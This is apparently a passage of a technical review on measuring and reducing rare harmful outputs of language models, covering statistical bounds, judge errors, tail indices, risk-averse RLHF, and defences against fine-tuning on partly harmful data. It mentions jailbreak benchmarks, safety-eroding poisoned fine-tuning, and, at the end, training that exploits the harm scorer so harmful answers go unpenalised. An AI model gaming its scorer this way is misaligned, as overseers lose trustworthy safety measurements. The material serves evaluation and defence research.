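If a model produces no failures in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a service that generates a million outputs a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

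Two samples with no failures are also hard to compare. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 sampled answers per model typically contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. This puts an upper limit of about 0.15% on both failure rates, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about two possible harm rates. The odds of the higher rate $p_u$ against the lower rate $p_s$ are multiplied by

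$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Suppose someone thinks that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. If the model then gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, the odds of the higher rate fall from 1 to 0.07. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only reduces the odds to 0.77. Reducing the odds tenfold would take 458 prompts with no harmful responses in the first case and about 4,600 in the second.

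Kaur also calculates that at the higher pair of rates, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate in that pair, because a harm rate of 1% should produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

Better attacks can provide more evidence than more prompts. Kaur gives an invented example in which an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the unsafe model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior to reduce the odds as much. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

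### Bootstrap intervals at the extremes

Researchers often calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the whole population. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the original scores, with replacement, and recalculates the percentile or average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The method works for almost any statistic, including the difference between two models.

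The bootstrap can't produce values more extreme than those in the original sample. If a test has no failures, every resample has none, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 37% of tests with 1,000 trials have no failures, so a nominal 95% bootstrap interval would contain the true rate at most 63% of the time. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same problem in climate science, where researchers estimate the probability of events that may never occur in their data.

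The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the Wilson interval runs from about 0 to 0.38%, and the Bayesian interval from about 0 to 0.37%. Their upper ends are slightly above the 0.3% limit because both intervals are two-sided.

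The bootstrap fails for the maximum, as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains. About 63% of resamples contain the highest score in the original sample, and none contain a higher one. The bootstrap works better for high percentiles, but in small samples the interval still depends on the gaps between a few scores. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) warns against bootstrap intervals for an expected maximum, the kind of measure *RealToxicityPrompts* uses.

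Heavy tails require much larger samples than light ones. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested the bootstrap on events with a probability of about one in 100,000. The bootstrap worked well with light-tailed data, but with heavy-tailed data its confidence intervals missed the true value far too often unless the sample had at least 10 million observations.

*Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (Litvinova and Silvapulle, 2020) gives a more favourable result. It proves that bootstrap intervals for high percentiles become accurate as the sample grows, and in its simulations the bootstrap did better overall than the standard formulas. The proof concerns what happens as the sample size goes to infinity, so it offers little reassurance about a percentile with seven scores above it.

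### When most of the flagged outputs are harmless

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It then flags 9 harmful outputs and about 100 harmless ones, so only 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful. The measured harm rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. The top 1% of harm scores may consist almost entirely of harmless outputs that the judge scored too high, in which case the 99th percentile mainly reflects the judge's errors.

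Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for such errors. If $m$ is the measured rate, $s$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, the true rate is

$$\theta=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.01089-0.01)/0.89=0.001$, the correct answer. But the tester has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from human-labelled outputs. If the tester estimates $f$ from 1,000 harmless outputs, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a standard error of 37 harmful outputs per 10,000, on an estimate of 10 per 10,000. Even if the tester knew $s$ and $f$ exactly, the standard error would be 12 per 10,000. The correction is useful for common failures, but it can't estimate a rate far below the judge's false alarm rate with any precision.

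People can instead read all 109 flagged outputs to identify the 9 harmful ones. The one harmful output that the judge missed is harder to find because it is among 9,891 unflagged outputs. If people read 300 of these at random and find nothing harmful, the rest could still include about 100 harmful outputs. Rescoring everything with a different judge is more efficient, because people can then read only the outputs on which the two judges disagree and those just below the cut-off.

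### How judges do on extreme outputs

Researchers usually validate judges on fairly clear examples, but the outputs in the tail are often strange. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and kept the outputs that a StrongREJECT judge scored above 0.5. People then rated 6,642 of these outputs and found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful.) The raters counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong, so a stricter definition would have given a lower figure.

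The researchers also tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Averaging their scores didn't help much, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests they almost unanimously gave the wrong answer.

The study included only outputs that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its figures therefore understate judges' accuracy across all outputs, but they are a fair guide to accuracy at the top of the harm distribution. They also cast some doubt on the harm probabilities reported by Angell and colleagues, who used a StrongREJECT judge too, though with a higher cut-off and without adversarial attacks.

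Other recent checks of judges found errors that varied in size and went in both directions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested judges on answers to jailbreaks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge on agents that store information from earlier tasks.

| Source | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Flagged outputs that were harmful |
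|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | not measured | not measured | 22% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 16.4% | 37.9% | not given |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 23.6% | at most 7.6% in any subject | not given |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 0–5% | not given | 50–69% |

If the true rate of harmful outputs were 10 in 10,000, the error rates in the MLCommons row would mean that only about one flagged output in 450 was harmful. MLCommons, an industry group, tuned its judges to miss few hazardous answers, accepting more false alarms. It warns against treating the resulting rates as precise, and grades each system by comparing it with a fixed reference. The comparison removes errors that affect all systems equally, but not those caused by one model's writing style.

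The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with people on 89.0% of examples but missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so comparing raw jailbreak rates would make biology look safer than it is. Correcting all outputs with the same pair of error rates would not fix this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that lets the error rates differ between groups of outputs, but it requires enough labeled examples in each group.

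### The tail index

Some researchers go further and estimate the shape of the tail, which could reveal a difference between models with the same mean and the same tail average. According to extreme value theory, scores above a high threshold $u$ often follow a generalised Pareto distribution approximately:

$$\Pr(S-u>y\mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scale parameter, and $\xi$ is the tail index. A positive index means a heavy tail, and a negative one means scores have an upper limit. At zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The Hill estimator, which Kwa and colleagues used on reward models, also estimates $\xi$, but only for heavy tails.

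Small differences in the index $\xi$ matter if someone uses the fitted curve to predict scores beyond the data. Suppose 5% of scores exceed the threshold and $\sigma=1$. The score that one output in a million exceeds is 10.8 above the threshold if $\xi=0$, 19.5 if $\xi=0.1$, and 6.6 if $\xi=-0.1$. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the upper ends of bootstrap intervals for such predictions may be too low. Profile likelihood intervals, which include every value that fits the data reasonably well, tend to be more cautious.

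Zhou compared four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo), with 30,000 toxicity scores each, mainly to test whether the tail index adds information beyond the mean and the tail average. The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Before the main runs, Zhou set five conditions, called gates, that a pair of models had to meet for a difference in tail index to count.

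| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal tail averages | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst 10% lies within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold |
| Goodness of fit | A statistical test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model |
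| Stability | Each model's index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points |

The two models' indices also had to differ by more than 0.10, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. No pair met all these requirements, which ruled out three results that could have been mistaken for discoveries.

### Three false positives

In a pilot with 2,000 completions per condition, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside Qwen. The estimated index rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the generalised Pareto distribution fitted well both times. But each condition had only 100 scores above the threshold, which was the 95th percentile. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

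The standard error of an estimated index is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of scores above the threshold. For the difference in the pilot, this gives a standard error of about 0.26, so chance alone could easily produce the observed difference of 0.28. To detect a difference of 0.10 with 80% probability, a standard test needs about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

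A ceiling on the scores caused another false result. In the full runs, the index at the 95th percentile was between 0.91 and 1.21, which suggests very heavy tails. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a toxicity probability. Most completions scored close to 0, so the scores above the 95th percentile stretched over a wide range and piled up just below 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fitted distribution for three of the four models.

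Zhou then converted each score $s$ to its logit, $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. On this scale, the distribution fitted all four models at the 99th percentile, and the indices were between −0.18 and 0, which means light tails. Zhou calls these the true tails, but the result describes the classifier's logits. A tail index always depends on the scale of the scores, and toxicity has no natural scale.

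The remaining false result came from trying several thresholds. On the logit scale, Zhou compared the models at each percentile from the 95th to the 99th. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met every requirement except stability, but only at the 97th percentile. Their indices differed there by 0.139, and the intervals did not overlap. A researcher who looked only at that threshold could have published the difference as a finding.

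The estimate for Qwen failed the stability gate because it changed too much at nearby thresholds. Zhou writes that it changed by more than 0.05 at both the 95th and the 99th percentile. But the published values for the 97th and the 99th are 0.008 and −0.004, a difference of only 0.012, so the change at the 95th must be what caused the rejection.

### One comparable pair

The negative result is weak evidence that tail shape never adds anything. Only one of the six pairs, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, had practically equal means and tail averages, so only that pair could be used to test this. At the 99th percentile, the threshold for the main comparison, their indices differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10.

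The method could easily have missed a real difference. In Zhou's simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, it detected a true difference of 0.10 about 46% of the time and one of 0.15 about 90% of the time. At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 scores per model above the threshold, fewer than the 500 that the sample-size gate requires. With that few scores, the standard-error formula implies that a true difference of 0.10 would produce non-overlapping intervals less than one time in ten.

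The stability gate is also impossible to apply in full at the 99th percentile, because no percentile lies two points above it. Zhou acknowledges choosing this threshold after seeing the data. No pair passed at the other four thresholds either, so the choice did not cause the negative result.

Zhou rescored the same completions by how improbable their words were according to Qwen2.5-3B. These scores have no ceiling, but the generalised Pareto distribution still didn't fit any model's scores. The published examples of extreme completions include JavaScript code and a stray end-of-text marker, which are unusual but not particularly harmful.

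The study therefore shows that a tail index can easily mislead, but not that it is useless. Its three false results are well documented. In simulations, pairs with no true difference rarely met the protocol's last two requirements, a difference above 0.10 and intervals that don't overlap. But the simulations did not test the gates for equal means, equal tail averages, fit or stability, and the protocol has yet to find a real difference between language models. Neither scorer was a reward model, so the study can't show whether tail shape matters for proxy rewards, where heavy-tailed errors are the danger.

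### What to put in a tail report

The table gives an invented example of a report on 10,000 toxicity scores.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's English traffic, with one answer each at temperature 1.0 |
| Scorer and scale | A named version of a toxicity classifier, giving probabilities from 0 to 1 without a transform |
| Judge errors | Shares of harmful outputs missed and harmless outputs flagged, measured on labelled outputs from this test |
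| Mean | 0.0043 |
| 90th percentile | 0.005, with 1,000 scores above it |
| 99th percentile | 0.06, with 100 scores above it (95% interval 0.05 to 0.08) |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.71, with 10 scores above it (95% interval 0.52 to 0.90) |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.28, from 100 scores (95% interval 0.22 to 0.34) |
| Extreme outputs | People read the 100 highest-scoring answers and judged 31 toxic, 60 harmless and 9 unclear |

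The counts matter because the 99.9th percentile looks as precise as the 90th when a report gives only the two values. The report should also give the method used to compute each interval. If several answers came from the same prompt, a bootstrap should resample whole prompts with all their answers, since answers to one prompt tend to be similar.

A report that includes a tail index should show it over a range of thresholds, with intervals. Zhou also recommends putting classifier probabilities on the logit scale and fixing the sample size in advance, large enough to detect the smallest difference worth publishing. The mean and the tail average should appear next to the index, because the index may add little information beyond them.

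Counting the extreme outputs is not enough. Zhou published three completions by Mistral-Nemo that Detoxify had scored between 0.995 and 0.998. One was a violent threat in a piece of fiction, another was a football fan swearing about his club's bad season, and the third quoted an argument between a driver and passengers. Their scores are almost identical, but a developer might want to block only the first, or none of them.

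## Training and filtering against the worst outputs

Developers can also target a tail measure, by training a model to improve its worst outputs or by filtering those outputs out. The mean may not reflect the improvement, and it can even worsen if a method slightly lowers the quality of ordinary answers to improve the worst ones. Researchers who propose such a method therefore have to report percentiles or tail averages alongside the mean.

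### Maximising the average of the worst answers

Ordinary RLHF maximises the mean proxy reward minus a penalty for drift. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced Risk-Averse RLHF, which maximises the average over the worst answers to each prompt instead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write its objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big],\qquad G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

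$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the values of $G$, where low values are bad. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary RLHF, while $\alpha=0.1$ trains on the worst tenth of answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues rank the sampled answers by reward and update the model on the low-scoring ones. At $\alpha=0.1$, only about ten of every 100 sampled answers affect the update, so training is noisier or needs more samples. Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Weighted Ensemble) replace the ranking with a standard formula for the tail average:

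$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\eta-Z,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

If four equally likely answers have rewards of 1, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha=0.25$, a threshold of $\eta=5$ gives $5-4\times1=1$, which is the average of the worst quarter. A threshold of 6 gives 0, so it is too high. During training, a small network learns the threshold for each prompt. Answers above the threshold all count as equally good, and any shortfall below it is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. This formulation makes the method easier to analyse, but the model still learns what to avoid from a small share of the answers.

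Liu and colleagues also train one model for many values of $\alpha$, so that a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a tiny open model, and five training levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows two of the three tasks. The safety score is the negative of a harm score, and the sentiment score is the probability that a film review is positive, so higher scores are better on both.

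| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The results don't include plain means, so the average of the worst 80% is the closest substitute. On sentiment, the model trained on the worst 90% of answers looks like the better of the two fixed models by this broad average. But its worst 20% of reviews score less than half as high as the other model's, and lower than before training. On safety, training on the worst 10% improved both measures, the tail much more than the broad average. The adjustable model roughly matched the better fixed model in every column, at levels of $\alpha$ not used in its training.

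These numbers are only rough. No sentiment score can exceed 1, so if the worst 20% of reviews average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most 0.82, but the published figure is 0.89. The standard deviation across five runs on this task is also about 0.25.

### Targets for single percentiles and for whole distributions

A developer may want to set a target for a particular percentile of the proxy reward. Requiring a 5th percentile of at least 2, for example, means that at most 5% of answers can score below 2. Training can push towards this target by reducing the reward of each answer that scores below 2. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users specify improvements at any percentile, for one reward or several, and enforces them by adding a term to the reward. They report that, in tests on conversation and code generation, quality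 improved significantly in the targeted tails while overall performance held steady. However, a target at the 5th percentile does not limit how bad the answers below it can be.

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) compares the new model with the reference model at every percentile. It builds on Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping the mean of a separate harm score, called the cost, below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the mean with

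$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u),\,0\big)\,du\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

$Q(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$, where higher is worse, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The weights $w$ set how much each percentile matters. Equal weights give the mean, weights on only the top percentiles give a tail average, and a spike at one quantile gives a single percentile.

To train with this constraint, RAD samples answers from both models and sorts them by cost. It then uses a smoothed version of optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to calculate how much each percentile of the new model's costs contributes to the integral. RAD gives an answer a bonus for every percentile value that its cost does not exceed, so the answers with the lowest costs get the most.

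The constraint counts decreases in cost and ignores increases. If costs fall by 20 across the lowest 60% of percentiles and rise by 30 across the top 5%, the equal-weight version records an improvement of 12 and meets a requirement of 10. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted cost improves by at least $\kappa$ if no percentile gets worse, and they say that the increases typically approach zero as training converges. Putting all the weight on the top percentiles would also prevent gains elsewhere from meeting the requirement while the tail gets worse.

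They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared each version with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The table shows four of the weightings. Positive differences mean RAD did better, and the ranges are standard deviations over three runs. The last two columns can be on different scales, so their signs matter more than their sizes.

| RAD weighting | Safe answers | Difference in mean cost | Difference in weighted cost |
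|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 |
| Single percentile | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |
| Tail average | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Exponential (rising towards the top) | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 |

The tail-average version's worst answers were clearly better than Safe RLHF's, but a report of only mean costs would have made it look like a failure. The single-percentile version was worse on the mean and no better at its own target. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently produces more safe answers than the baselines, but the equal and single-percentile versions produced fewer than Safe RLHF's 93%. All were far above the 55% produced by the model before reinforcement learning.

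The reward model also scored the tail-average version as less helpful than Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues say that this trade-off may be desirable in medical or legal uses, and that four other versions, including the exponential one, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The exponential version improved the tail without clearly worsening mean cost or helpfulness.

### A limit on how many safety examples get worse

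Because a limit on the mean leaves room for severe failures, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tune a model on a new task while limiting how many examples in a safety dataset get worse:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\;\le\;\alpha.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much the log-probability of the desired safe answer to example $i$ has fallen since fine-tuning began, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the drop exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, so at most 5% of safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely.

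Gradient-based training can't use this count directly. The indicator is flat except at the threshold, so a small change to the model usually doesn't alter it. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never below it:

$$\phi(\Delta_i)=\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big).$$

The ramp equals 1 at the threshold and keeps rising beyond it, so if its average over all examples is at most $\alpha$, the share of examples past the threshold is also at most $\alpha$. The bound is conservative, because a model can exceed the ramp limit while still meeting the original limit on that share.

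The experiments use $\beta=10$, which simplifies the ramp to $10\max(\Delta_i,0)$. The constraint then requires the average drop, with every improvement counted as zero, to be at most 0.005 nats. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of examples can have a drop above 0.1. In these experiments, the limit on the tail is therefore a very strict limit on an average. If one example in 200 lost a full nat, the average would reach the limit even if no other example got worse. It differs from a limit on an ordinary average mainly because safe answers that became more likely can't offset others that became less likely.

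This ramp also gives the same weight to every example that got worse, whether its safe answer lost 0.01 nats or 5. Entesari and Fazlyab discuss an exponential bound, $e^{\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)}$, that would give the largest losses the most weight, but they use the ramp in their experiments.

### Correcting the gradient

Let $L$ be the loss on the new task and $g$ the average of the ramp minus $\alpha$, so that the constraint holds when $g\le0$. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$. The method looks for the closest direction $d$ to this one that satisfies

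$$\nabla g\cdot d\;\le\;-\kappa g,$$

where $\kappa$ controls how quickly training may use up the remaining room. The solution is

$$d=-\nabla L-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

If the ordinary direction already meets the condition, $\lambda$ is zero and the direction stays the same. At the edge of the permitted region, where $g=0$, the correction removes only the part of the step that would raise $g$. For example, if the ordinary direction is $(3,4)$ and $\nabla g=(1,0)$, the corrected direction is $(0,4)$. If the model has already broken the limit, the condition forces it back toward the permitted region. This approach needs no penalty weight tuned against the task loss.

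In theory, a model that starts within the limit stays there if training changes it continuously and uses the exact values of $g$ and its gradient. In practice, each step estimates both from ten safety examples. A kind of failure that affects 5% of the safety dataset would be missing from about 60% of such batches. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small buffer to the constraint to allow for the estimation error.

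### The test with half-poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab ran their tests on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The resulting "aligned" model served as the reference. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful answers to harmful prompts. The ordinary tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, sorting news stories by topic and solving school mathematics problems.

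Afterwards, each model answered 700 new harmful prompts. A moderation classifier gave each answer a probability for each category of harm, and the highest probability became the answer's harm score. The headline score is the share of answers with a harm score above 0.4. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews, including two rival defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT. Results after fine-tuning are averages of three runs.

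| Model | Headline | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 0.161 | 0.248 | 0.365 | 0.531 | 0.707 | 0.824 | 0.938 |
| Aligned | 0.350 | 0.094 | 0.164 | 0.296 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.961 |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 0.546 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.446 | 0.705 | 0.890 | 0.947 | 0.992 |
| SafeLoRA | 0.363 | 0.099 | 0.169 | 0.298 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 0.840 | 0.970 |
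| AsFT | 0.371 | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0.287 | 0.541 | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.965 |
| Chance constraint | 0.340 | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.272 | 0.494 | 0.726 | 0.827 | 0.947 |

For the fine-tuned models, the percentiles mostly match the headline figure. Entesari and Fazlyab compared nine such models, one trained without a defence, one with the chance constraint and seven with rival defences. Fine-tuning without a defence raised every percentile above the aligned model's, while the chance constraint kept every percentile slightly below that model's. Ranking the nine by the 90th percentile instead of the headline figure gives the same order, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places.

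The alignment step made most answers milder, but the worst became slightly worse. The headline score fell from 0.430 to 0.350, and every percentile up to the 75th fell too, but the 90th, 95th and 99th all rose. The rise of 0.03 at the 90th percentile could be chance, since only about 70 answers score above it.

Entesari and Fazlyab say that their method leaves the aligned model's safety essentially intact, but the results for the larger Qwen model and the mathematics task are reasons to doubt this.

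| Fine-tuned with the chance constraint | Headline, aligned | Headline, after | 90th percentile, aligned | 90th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B, film reviews | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.836 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, news | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.781 | 0.822 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, mathematics | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.781 | 0.857 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics, 5% harmful data | 0.350 | 0.386 | 0.738 | 0.837 |
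| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics, 50% harmful data | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.738 | 0.780 |

For Qwen-3.5-9B, the headline number barely moved, but the 90th percentile rose on all three tasks. Each rise is only 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations across runs, so none is convincing alone. The clearest case is Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics with only 5% harmful data, where the headline number rose by 0.036 and the 90th percentile by 0.099, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs. On the same task with 50% harmful data, SafeLoRA and the chance constraint had almost identical headline numbers (0.358 and 0.360), but SafeLoRA had the lower 90th percentile (0.720 against 0.780).

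The percentiles also give some support to the theory, under which a looser limit should allow a worse tail. When Entesari and Fazlyab raised the tolerated share $\alpha$ from 1% to 20%, the 90th percentile rose at every step, though only from 0.704 to 0.730. The headline figure moved up and down with no trend.

The 99th percentile is of little use for comparing the models. On film reviews, all nine fine-tuned models score between 0.947 and 1 there, close to the ceiling, and only about seven answers lie above that percentile. For Llama-3.1-8B, even lower percentiles were near the ceiling, so the paper reports the median instead. The tail results therefore cover two of the three models.

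Llama also shows that protecting a reference model is of limited use when that model is already unsafe. Training on safe answers raised Llama's headline rate of harmful answers, as judged by the classifier, from 0.553 to 0.786. Fine-tuning on film reviews with the chance constraint then kept the rate close to that level, at 0.776.

None of the rival defences applies the same gradient correction to an ordinary limit on the average, so it is unclear whether the gains come from treating the tail differently or from the correction itself. This matters particularly because the ramp in the experiments is itself a limit on an average.

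### A filter calibrated against human ratings

A filter blocks some of a model's answers without changing the model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose the filter's cut-off so that a tail average of human harm ratings stays below a set limit. The filter uses a classifier's harm score because people can't rate every answer before it is sent. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set thresholds with statistical guarantees.

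To calibrate the filter, a developer samples several answers to each of many prompts. The classifier and human raters both score every answer. For any cut-off $\lambda$, each prompt gets the highest, meaning worst, human rating among its answers with classifier scores below $\lambda$, or zero if there are none. Suppose a prompt has three answers with classifier scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and human ratings of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.2 gives the prompt a rating of 0.05, while cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.7 both give it 0.5.

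Raising the cut-off can only admit more answers, so a prompt's rating never falls. The developer calculates the tail average $\hat R(\lambda)$ over the $n$ prompts and adds a margin for sampling error:

$$\hat R(\lambda)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma(\lambda)$ measures the spread that affects the tail average, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The chosen cut-off is the highest one where this total stays within the limit both there and at every lower cut-off. In use, the service samples answers until one scores below the cut-off, or else declines to answer.

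The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the service has to generate more answers. Calibration compensates for the classifier's mistakes by lowering the cut-off, so more answers fail. If one answer in 20 passes, the service has to generate 20 on average to get one that passes.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA 2 7B on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, using 6,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing. They set limits from 0.15 to 0.35 on the average of the worst half, quarter or tenth of harm ratings. On the test prompts, the tail averages stayed within the limits, and the service needed fewer samples when the classifier agreed better with the ratings. They don't report mean ratings, but the mean can't exceed a tail average, so each limit also caps the mean.

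The "human" ratings in this test came from Detoxify, not people, and the classifier was a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data. A test of the same size with human raters could require them to rate 192,000 answers, up to 32 for each of 6,000 calibration prompts.

Chen and colleagues prove the guarantee for their preferred version only in the limit as the number of calibration prompts grows without bound. The other two versions, which are more cautious, have guarantees for finite samples but rejected more answers. All three assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may not hold when the setting changes. They suggest reweighting the calibration data to correct for a shift, but leave this to future work.

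### Usefulness and computing time

The drawback of the chance constraint is clearest on the mathematics task. When half the fine-tuning data was poisoned, Qwen-3.5-4B solved 63.3% of problems after fine-tuning without a defence, but only 26.7% with the constraint. Before fine-tuning, it solved 28.0%.

Entesari and Fazlyab answer that the chance constraint is meant to find the highest accuracy compatible with the aligned model's level of harm. It does well by that standard here, because the aligned model solved only 17.0% of problems, and SafeLoRA and AsFT solved about 14%. They argue that those two defences achieved low harm by failing to learn the task. That argument doesn't apply to Qwen-3.5-9B on film reviews, where both defences had slightly higher accuracy than the chance constraint and lower harm on both the headline measure and the 90th percentile.

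The correction also roughly doubles the time per training step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds in one test, because it needs a second gradient. A faster variant combines the two gradients, but its 90th percentile was 0.802 on mathematics, against 0.645 for the full method in the same comparison.

### When training exploits the score that defines the tail

Over-optimisation can also undermine a tail objective, which depends on a proxy score to identify the worst outputs. If the scorer rates a harmful answer as safe, that answer falls outside the measured tail and the objective does not penalise it.

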